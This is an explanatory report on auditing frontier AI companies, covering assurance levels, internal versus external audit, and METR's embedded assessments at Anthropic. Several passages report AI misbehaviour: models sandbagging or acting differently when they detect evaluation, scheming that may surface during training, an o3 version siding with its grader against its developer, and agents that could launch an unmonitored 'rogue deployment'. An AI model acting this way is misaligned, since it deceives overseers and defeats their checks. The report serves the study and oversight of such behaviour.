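When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. At least two have one now, but the advertised work is mostly financial. OpenAI's job advertisement for an *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader* describes a team that is building internal audit "from the ground up" and will report to executives, regulators and the board. The job covers areas such as accounting, payroll, tax and regulatory compliance, and the wider team will also look at technology and cybersecurity. The advertisement doesn't mention testing models for dangerous abilities.

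Anthropic has a head of internal audit and a team preparing for the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on financial controls, according to another job advertisement, *Head of IT SOX*. The person hired will test the computer controls behind the company's accounts as it prepares to go public. Either company may have other auditors who work on safety, since each advertisement describes only one post. But the two advertisements suggest that ordinary corporate needs, including a stock-market listing, led both companies to set up the departments.

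The companies' safety frameworks promise little more. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft the highest score for internal audit, 50 percent, because it places its framework under the company's "independent internal audit", though they couldn't tell whether those auditors would examine AI risks or only check procedures. Anthropic got 25 percent for promising internal compliance reviews and independent checks of its risk assessments. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia got zero. (The paper gives the number of companies with zero as seven in some places and nine in another.)

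These scores measure what companies have written down. Meta and Amazon are listed companies and almost certainly employ internal auditors for their accounts, so their zeros mean that their AI safety frameworks give those auditors no role. Google DeepMind's framework mentions governance reviews without naming who conducts them. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended that the company establish an independent audit and an executive risk officer, and said it was still unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

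OpenAI and Anthropic could probably meet the accord's 31 December deadline for an internal team by adding that team's work to the duties of their new audit departments, which already have a reporting line to the board. The departments would still need people who can judge the quality of a virology test, a skill that neither job advertisement lists.

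## What an independent external audit would examine, and the four proposed levels of assurance

An internal auditor who judged the virology test perfectly would still work for the company that wants to sell the model. For that reason, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors don't think internal audit alone can reassure outsiders. Their January 2026 paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, sets out what an outside auditor should examine, how much the company should reveal and how much confidence readers should place in the result.

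Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI and left in October 2024. Alongside the paper, he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits and works on standards for them. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. AVERI doesn't plan to sell audits, but it runs trial audits to show that they can work. It takes no cash from frontier developers or their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), but it accepts free use of several developers' models. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage also lists current and former employees of those companies among the donors and says that no single donor provides most of the money.

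Under the proposal, the auditor would judge a company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse of a model by criminals, unintended behaviour, theft and sabotage, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

### Why audit the whole company

An accurate test of one model can still give a false impression of the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen, all of which are possible in the virology case.

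The company probably has many models besides the one on sale, including research versions that only its staff use and special versions for large customers. An auditor could truthfully report that the public model refuses to help with pathogens while employees use a stronger one with no filter. The finding would also be out of date if engineers loosened the filter or gave the model a new tool a week after the audit, even though the model's weights had not changed.

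Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses a dangerous question might answer it in harmless-looking pieces, spread over several conversations. A company might also protect its public product well but its internal computers badly, and a thief who copied the model's weights could run it without the product's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen. Conversely, good controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

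The auditors would therefore examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of chip activity can reveal a large training run that the company didn't disclose. Interviews and meeting minutes can show who can overrule the safety team and whether anyone did so before the last launch.

This makes the audit harder to do well. A model test produces a score that others can try to reproduce, but a judgement about a company's safety culture rests largely on what people say in interviews. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture, and they say the field still needs a standard way to combine this evidence into one verdict. Still, the alternative is to leave out internal use and security, where some of the worst failures could start.

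### Four levels of assurance

The paper's AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grade how much confidence an audit can give, not the company itself. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor, so customers would learn little from an advertisement that mentioned the level but left out the conclusion.

The cost figures in the table are loose estimates, which Brundage and colleagues offer "with very high uncertainty".

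| Level | Length | Rough cost | When the paper expected it to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already, in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years, with continuing access | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, if large investments began soon |
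| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, on the same condition |

**AAL-1** covers one AI system. The auditor can prompt several versions of it, read its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The company also supplies an organisation chart, some documents about the system, a few interviews and signed statements about matters the auditor can't check. In the virology case, the auditor would spend a few weeks trying to get dangerous answers to its own questions.

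Such an audit can catch a model that gives dangerous help under standard tests, or a safeguard that plainly doesn't work. It would probably miss an ability that takes great skill to draw out, and it can't reveal an undisclosed model or a gap between the company's paperwork and what its staff do. The auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other professions wouldn't call this an audit. They count a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

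**AAL-2** depends mainly on evidence that the auditor gathers. The auditor sees part of the model's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of the company's computing use, and reports of past incidents. The company provides its unredacted safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and lets the auditor interview staff from safety, security, policy and product teams. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model on sale is the one that passed them.

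At AAL-2, an auditor could find out whether someone had moved the virology threshold the week before release, because the decision records and the people involved would be available. This level of audit can expose sloppy work, cherry-picked results and policies that nobody follows. But the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't lying, so a secret training run or a careful fraud could go undetected. The paper sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might mean, for example, any company that produced a system within three months of the best at some point in the previous year.

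At **AAL-3**, several auditors have access to the whole company for years. They can inspect the weights and training data, interview anyone relevant, and review major training runs and releases as the company decides on them. Automated monitoring alerts them to changes, and the certificate lapses if an important assumption stops being true. An oversight body receives the unredacted reports, and somebody other than the company pays for the audit. The auditors should detect most concealment, including undisclosed large training runs, but a company could still deceive them by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others.

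Under **AAL-4**, auditors assume that the company, or a government behind it, will cheat whenever it can. Chips would produce cryptographic evidence of what they had run, and inspectors would take some of them apart to look for tampering. Several audit teams, independent of one another, would make surprise visits, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues have in mind arms control, such as an agreement between the United States and China on basic AI safety. Even this level leaves some risk from new ways of cheating or unknown flaws in the cryptography.

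The paper doesn't say who should have to undergo AAL-3 or AAL-4. It calls AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for now, and asks the leading companies to try parts of both. The White House accord doesn't mention levels, so a signatory could probably keep its promise with a few weeks of AAL-1 work on one model, while a rival spent years on something closer to AAL-3.

### Companies and models that behave well only when tested

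Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls differently on the road. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to US Environmental Protection Agency figures cited by BTW Media. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of making AI safety tests proof against deception.

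An AI company wouldn't need such elaborate software. It could give the auditor a more cautious model than the one it sells, or train the model on the auditor's questions. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (grodino, 2025) points out that a company that knows both the questions and the scoring method can easily adjust its model's answers to pass.

A model might also behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* applies the legal term for software like Volkswagen's to several AI behaviours that researchers have documented separately. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. According to the paper, the system in each case detects that it is being evaluated and quietly changes its behaviour. This is a harder problem than Volkswagen's because the test results could mislead an honest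 company as well as its auditor.

A company's signed statements offer little protection against deception. In early September 2015, Volkswagen scored 91 out of 100 in a long survey of corporate behaviour, with perfect marks for compliance and anti-corruption (Fortune, 2015). Ten days later, its chief executive apologised for the emissions fraud. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on the company's word, and so could make the same mistake as the people who ran that survey.

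AAL-2 better protects the auditor from being misled. Besides checking the model's digital fingerprint, the auditor can examine part of its inner workings, which may help reveal sandbagging. Researchers exposed the gap between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The closest equivalent for AI is probably to compare a model's test results with records of how it behaves for customers, which requires much deeper access than AAL-1 provides.

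Keeping test questions secret also helps, but it is difficult. An evaluator who sends questions through a developer's servers reveals them to the developer, while a developer that hands over its weights risks losing its most valuable property. In August 2026, AVERI, Google and other partners reported a way to avoid both problems, which MINT Research describes in detail. Google's model and AVERI's questions were encrypted and placed in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Both sides approved the code before it ran. AVERI alone then decrypted and graded the answers.

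The trial had large gaps. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and checked the proof that the enclave was genuine. The trial tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model about a year old that fitted on a single chip. Google received a confidential report, and the public got no score. The computing overhead should be under 5 percent, but the legal agreements and code reviews took a lot of work. Even a perfect enclave would hide the questions only from the company, because the model still has to process them and might recognise that it is being tested.

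Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, wants outsiders to start examining models during training. In a July 2026 essay that MINT Research summarises, Apollo argues that scheming may appear partway through training but no longer be visible in the final version, which is the one everybody tests. It proposes that assessors examine intermediate versions, then training data, and finally how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it intends to sell or supply such assessments.

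There is some evidence that these traits can change a lot during training. Apollo tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 40 percent of the time, and a late version did so 87 percent of the time. The behaviour stayed visible, so the result doesn't show that a model can hide a trait before release, but it does suggest that an auditor who had seen both versions would know what to look for.

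### Internal and external audit compared

The two kinds of auditor have different strengths, and each is weak where the other is fairly strong.

| | Internal auditor | External auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The developer, though the board can protect the post | A separate organisation, whose fee the developer may pay |
| Access | Potentially everything, all year | Whatever the contract or the law allows, often for a few weeks |
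| Speed | Can start the day a problem appears | Must first agree terms, pass security checks and learn the systems |
| Confidentiality | Secrets stay inside the company | Needs secure rooms, company laptops or encrypted testing |
| Audience | Managers and the board | The board, perhaps a regulator, and the public through a summary |
| Incentive to report bad news | Weak if managers control the auditor's career | Stronger, unless the auditor wants the next contract |
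| What it can prove | To directors, whether staff follow the company's rules | To outsiders, whether the company's claims hold up, within the limits of the audit's level |

Boeing's experience shows that an employer can make its employees afraid to speak up. The American aviation regulator let some Boeing staff certify aircraft on its behalf. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites internal surveys in which 39 percent of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

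External auditors feel pressure too, because an offended client can hire another auditor. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients to keep each one under 15 percent, and Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of such companies in the United States at five to ten. The firm would have to take on other work or accept a looser limit.

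Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but they don't settle who should pay for audits. The money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy. There is little evidence beyond an experiment with pollution auditors in India. MINT Research reports that Brundage has since suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". This would remove much of the pressure on auditors to please the companies they audit without requiring a new source of money, provided that whoever selects the auditor is also independent.

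The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst. The company could correct factual errors and fix problems before publication, so the summary would need to include both the auditor's original findings and the company's fixes.

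An audit under this scheme carries no penalty of its own, but others might act on a bad finding. The company could lose a government contract or pay higher insurance premiums, and a regulator could use the finding to help prove a breach.

An external auditor would do much better work at a company that already had internal auditors. An outsider cannot read years of logs in three months, and depends on someone having kept them. Internal auditors can also follow up on the external report's criticisms. Accountants auditing a listed company are already allowed to use some of its internal auditors' work once they have checked its quality.

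An external audit also helps the internal auditors, because managers will find it harder to suppress their warnings if they know an outsider will read the file. An external auditor who has examined several developers can also tell the board whether a practice that managers call normal is actually normal. But an outsider who accepts the internal team's evidence without checking it will repeat the team's mistakes. So in the earlier example of 10,000 releases, the external auditor should pick a new sample of 59.

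### What would the auditor judge against?

An obvious objection to these audits is that nobody has produced detailed, widely accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI, as Brundage and colleagues concede. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as independence, access and conflicts of interest. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard". It does not settle how much help with a pathogen is too much for a model to give.

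A compliance review avoids this difficulty by using the company's own safety framework as the standard. Illinois has chosen this approach in a law signed in July 2026, which will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. The audits are to confirm that companies comply with "their own standards", according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that developers must show the auditor unredacted versions of what they publish under the law, but may impose security and confidentiality rules.

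A review like this can begin before a national standard exists, but a company can pass it by keeping weak promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies' frameworks often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and describe their safeguards vaguely. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply the law and best practice as well. This is reasonable, but until somebody writes the best practice down, each auditor will have to decide what it is, and companies may look for the most lenient one.

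Detailed criteria could also do harm if companies learned to satisfy them without becoming safer. The paper therefore recommends stable goals, practices that auditors can revise quickly, and an oversight body that can punish poor audits.

The methods are immature as well. A test of dangerous abilities shows only what the testers managed to draw out, so it cannot rule out that the model is capable of worse. Developers also limit how many questions evaluators can ask, update the model halfway through a test, or switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy. Outside testers have rarely had more than a few weeks, and have sometimes had only days.

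Some may object that AI evaluation is too immature to support audits. Stating the assurance level at least shows readers how little a short test can establish. A better reply is that much of an audit doesn't depend on AI evaluation. Checking who approved a release, whether a filter was switched on and who could copy the weights is ordinary audit and security work. The objection applies most strongly to AAL-1, which relies mainly on testing a model, and less to the longer and more expensive AAL-2, so the field's immaturity is a poor reason for a company to choose AAL-1.

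### Too few auditors, and what they would cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations together have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Their approximate figures were 21 to 50 staff at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo, and more than 100 technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. The developers try to hire the same people, often for much more money.

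In an interview with Kahn, Brundage proposed assembling "dream teams" from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, AI safety nonprofits and universities, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole report. The paper also proposes formal qualifications and extra training for academic researchers, and notes that product-testing laboratories multiplied once enough manufacturers needed them. Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably provide the lower levels of assurance broadly, but not the highest levels if every developer asked at once. A law or accord with a very short deadline might produce rushed audits.

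Lawsuits could shrink the supply of auditors further. An audit firm is usually much smaller than a frontier developer, and a critical report might reduce the developer's market value by billions. Auditors could then reasonably decline to audit the riskiest systems, which most need it. The paper suggests legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice, with limits so that people harmed by a model can still hold someone liable.

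The fees look small beside these companies' revenue and research budgets. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would be 0.2 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which California's heavier duties begin. An AAL-3 audit at $5 million a year would be 0.5 percent of the $1 billion research budget in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause. The company would also have to spend staff time answering the auditors and might have to delay a launch. Either could easily cost more than the fee.

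The cost of an audit matters more to a start-up with a good model and little revenue. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some small companies might abandon a product rather than pay for even a basic audit. They also worry that careful developers will pay for audits and lose ground to rivals that don't. Insurers, investors and large customers could spread the burden by demanding audits from everyone. But their pressure would have little effect on a developer that sells nothing. The paper's example is Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritize releasing products.

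## METR's assessments inside Anthropic and other companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the nonprofit that did one of the first AAL-1 reviews, studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their agents. In 2026 it got much deeper access to those companies. It published a joint assessment of four companies in May, and in August some of its staff began eleven weeks of work at Anthropic.

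### A pilot at four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal model and read its raw chain of thought. They also gave METR non-public information about their models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored the models, and how fast the work was progressing. The assessment covered the four weeks to 16 March. Because METR was assessing companies rather than particular models, it didn't have to wait for a product release.

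METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company reviewed the non-public information about itself and approved what METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report on all four. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, and made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments. The companies had no right to approve the text, though some earlier agreements had required METR to get such approval.

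METR organized its evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very robust against security and monitoring.

METR was unusually frank about the pilot's weaknesses, mostly in a footnote. Any company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the disclosures, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked its private report and left. METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that some supporting details were removed without a note.

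METR also held back some unflattering claims when the evidence wasn't solid and the point wasn't central, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It depends on good relations with them, and acknowledges that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. One reader commented that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. The missing comparisons matter because a regulator with few examiners would want to know which of the four companies to visit first.

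### What Anthropic agreed to in October

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not the others followed. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. They can use internal tools and systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk team.

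Anthropic can't veto what the independent evaluators publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it doesn't make everything about its safety work public because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

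Few people would argue with the first reason. The second could cover a great deal, because a record of how much computing power a training run used would interest both a rival and anyone trying to judge how fast the company is moving. METR has some protection against undisclosed redactions, since it is allowed to tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the missing material. In the spring pilot, METR used its own judgement about which redactions to mention.

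Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These evaluators get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. These weaker terms could matter a lot in the virology case, because a biosecurity group would be the natural choice to judge whether the questions were hard enough.

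METR's own agreements with Anthropic varied widely within a few months. The table sets three of them beside the spring pilot.

| METR's work | What METR had to go on | What the company could do to the public text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models with raw reasoning, and non-public information from four companies | Redact non-public information about itself, or leave the pilot unannounced |
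| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Ten working days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one staff interview | Review and edit the summary |
| Review of a risk report's section on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Only the company's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part |
| Study of AI's effect on research speed, 5 November 2026 | Eleven weeks of work, internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact any non-public information, though METR could say so |

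In the September test, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the result. The October review appeared five days after Anthropic announced the new access, but METR had agreed to do it earlier, under the old terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions during its review, which is to Anthropic's credit. But a veto can distort the public record even when every published review is unaltered, because the public can't read the reviews a company blocks. Dropping the veto is therefore probably the most valuable part of the October terms.

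Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk, because a small nonprofit that knows several companies' secrets is an attractive target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May others probed METR's public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR (2026) believes neither incident exposed anything sensitive, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. Having the six evaluators work on Anthropic's equipment should keep some of the most sensitive material off METR's computers.

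### Twice the previous pace

The most ambitious result of this access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which set out to determine whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI. If it is, each model helps produce its successor sooner, and the people responsible for safety have less time to test each one.

The work began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the programme, and ended on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The evaluators interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on model performance, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they also looked at employee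 surveys and results for unreleased models. They didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with clear answers, about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

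The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before then. A ratio of 1.9 means that one year now brings as much improvement as about 23 months did before. The last column of the table converts METR's other figures in the same way.

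| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Months of earlier progress now made in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 24 |
| Main calculation | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| The index with every developer's models included | 1.4 | 17 |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes that one method is correct. With another method, the speed-up could almost disappear. The 1.4 figure is also hard to interpret, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

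METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, then on the simplest reading Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

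Most of the evidence concerns tasks that someone can mark right or wrong. Anthropic's models might be improving much more slowly at work with no agreed answer, such as deciding which research idea to pursue. The summary of an Associated Press story, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), omits this qualification and states only that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

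The study's length and its use of internal records and interviews look closest to AAL-2 in Brundage and colleagues' terms. But METR set out to answer a scientific question about speed, not to audit the company, and a good answer doesn't establish whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises or whether its controls work. Anthropic mentioned the White House accord when it announced METR's access, so it may be counting on the programme to provide the outside auditor it promised there. If so, METR or somebody else will also have to examine the controls.

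### What METR saw in the private report

METR's second document, published the same day, is more like an audit. Anthropic had issued a risk report in August with a section on the dangers of automated research. METR read both the public and private versions, along with a lot of other internal data.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions, which gave somewhat different impressions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been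 more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was accurate if the true figure was 1.97. But a reader could easily have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and so thought the company was further from 2 than its own staff did. Someone with only the public report couldn't have caught this, so the correction, though modest, is a good example of why it is useful to give outsiders access.

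In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to give a company time to prepare, so a company that recognises the crossing late loses some of that time, even if nothing bad has happened yet.

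### What a reader can check

METR could state its main conclusions about the pace of research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details it took out might help rival companies move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

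Readers can still see from the spread of 1.1 to 2.9 how much the answer depends on the method. Anyone with enough money can also run the released Claude models on public benchmarks and check whether the newer ones have improved faster. METR's list gives some idea of what kinds of evidence are missing, so a sceptic can at least ask whether the conclusion relies too heavily on them.

The 80 percent figure is much harder to check. To judge it, a reader would need to know what Anthropic's researchers do with AI, how long the same work took them before, and what else changed in late 2025. Nobody outside can repeat the interviews or inspect the results for unreleased models. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported. So far, no second team has repeated METR's study of Anthropic.

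METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, which makes its word harder to rely on than if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had described this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims about it are too vague to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring it. In Cotra's view, evaluators should instead work like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Outside researchers would have to trust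 that an evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgement on hard questions.

She expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. Developers could learn safety methods from one another, which they find hard to do in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have much less to gain from moving quickly, could help set standards. Everybody could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether the work was careful or a favour to the company, so a company can get away with hiring the friendliest evaluator it can find.

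Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, but the November study still falls well short of her standard, through no obvious fault of METR's. Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. A detailed account of how the company uses AI to speed up research could help its rivals do the same, which would worsen the problem METR was measuring. Anthropic would also lose a commercial advantage. An outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed, because both would lead the company to redact the same paragraphs.

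One partial solution would be to let a second evaluator or a government body read the redacted evidence, under the same duty of secrecy, and state publicly whether it agrees with METR. Rivals would learn nothing new, and readers would have two judgements to compare. This would help only if the second reviewer were independent of both METR and Anthropic, and critics already doubt METR's independence from Anthropic.

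### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic likened the six METR employees to resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside a large bank all year. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, had attacked that comparison in September, after Amodei first made it and a month before Anthropic published its terms. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not.

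The main objection concerns friendships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants METR would probably have to decline the job. Even an honest evaluator who has to choose between "about two" and "less than two" may find the gentler wording more reasonable when a friend wrote it.

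The next complaint is about METR's financial ties to AI companies. METR takes no cash from them but accepts free tokens, meaning free use of their models, which Gyges points out are the main thing these companies sell. METR also has indirect ties to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that gets most of its money from Anthropic investors. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits to having no proof.

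METR's rules address the direct version of this problem. METR relies on donations and has never accepted funding from an AI company. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it probably doesn't need any single donor's approval to survive.

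These rules don't stop an investor in Anthropic from supporting METR through a foundation, and they don't cover friendships. Gyges's complaint about free tokens seems the weakest, because nobody can test a model without using it, and METR used the tokens from the November study mostly to analyse data. Losing free tokens would hurt METR far less than losing access to the models, and it would face that threat even if it paid for every token.

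Accepting cash from AI companies can also be a respectable policy. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in larger and older industries. A paid evaluator can afford more staff but may be tempted to please the company to win its next contract. METR avoids that temptation by relying on donors, but most organisations that might one day audit AI companies couldn't raise $71 million in donations.

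Gyges's point about size is harder to answer. METR had told the press that it employed about 35 people, while Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges doubts that more than a tiny fraction of the 35 work directly on evaluations. That looks too pessimistic, since METR lists 27 technical staff besides its leaders, but having six of them at one company already takes up a large share. If METR gave the same attention to all four companies in its spring pilot, it would need 24 people, leaving hardly anyone for its other research. The new money will help if METR can find people to hire.

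A team of six can't watch everything Anthropic does, but with the right to look anywhere, it can pick the places where a problem would matter most. Before the embedded programme began, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from another group later did a similar exercise at OpenAI, whose own programme brought in four outside assessors. Such exercises can find particular faults, but they can't establish that nothing is wrong elsewhere.

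METR's published criticism is the best evidence of its independence. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR wouldn't have written that, or its November remark about the early warning threshold, if it only wanted to please friends at Anthropic. But METR's own account of the spring pilot shows that concern for its relationships with the companies influences what it publishes. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. That would be cheap and would give readers better evidence than either side's word.

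METR's evaluators work inside the company they assess, as bank examiners do, but they have none of an examiner's powers. An examiner works for a government agency that can order a bank to change, and the bank can't remove an examiner for being difficult, though these powers haven't always been enough to save a bank. METR can't compel Anthropic to answer a question, fix a fault or delay a release, and Gyges is right that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

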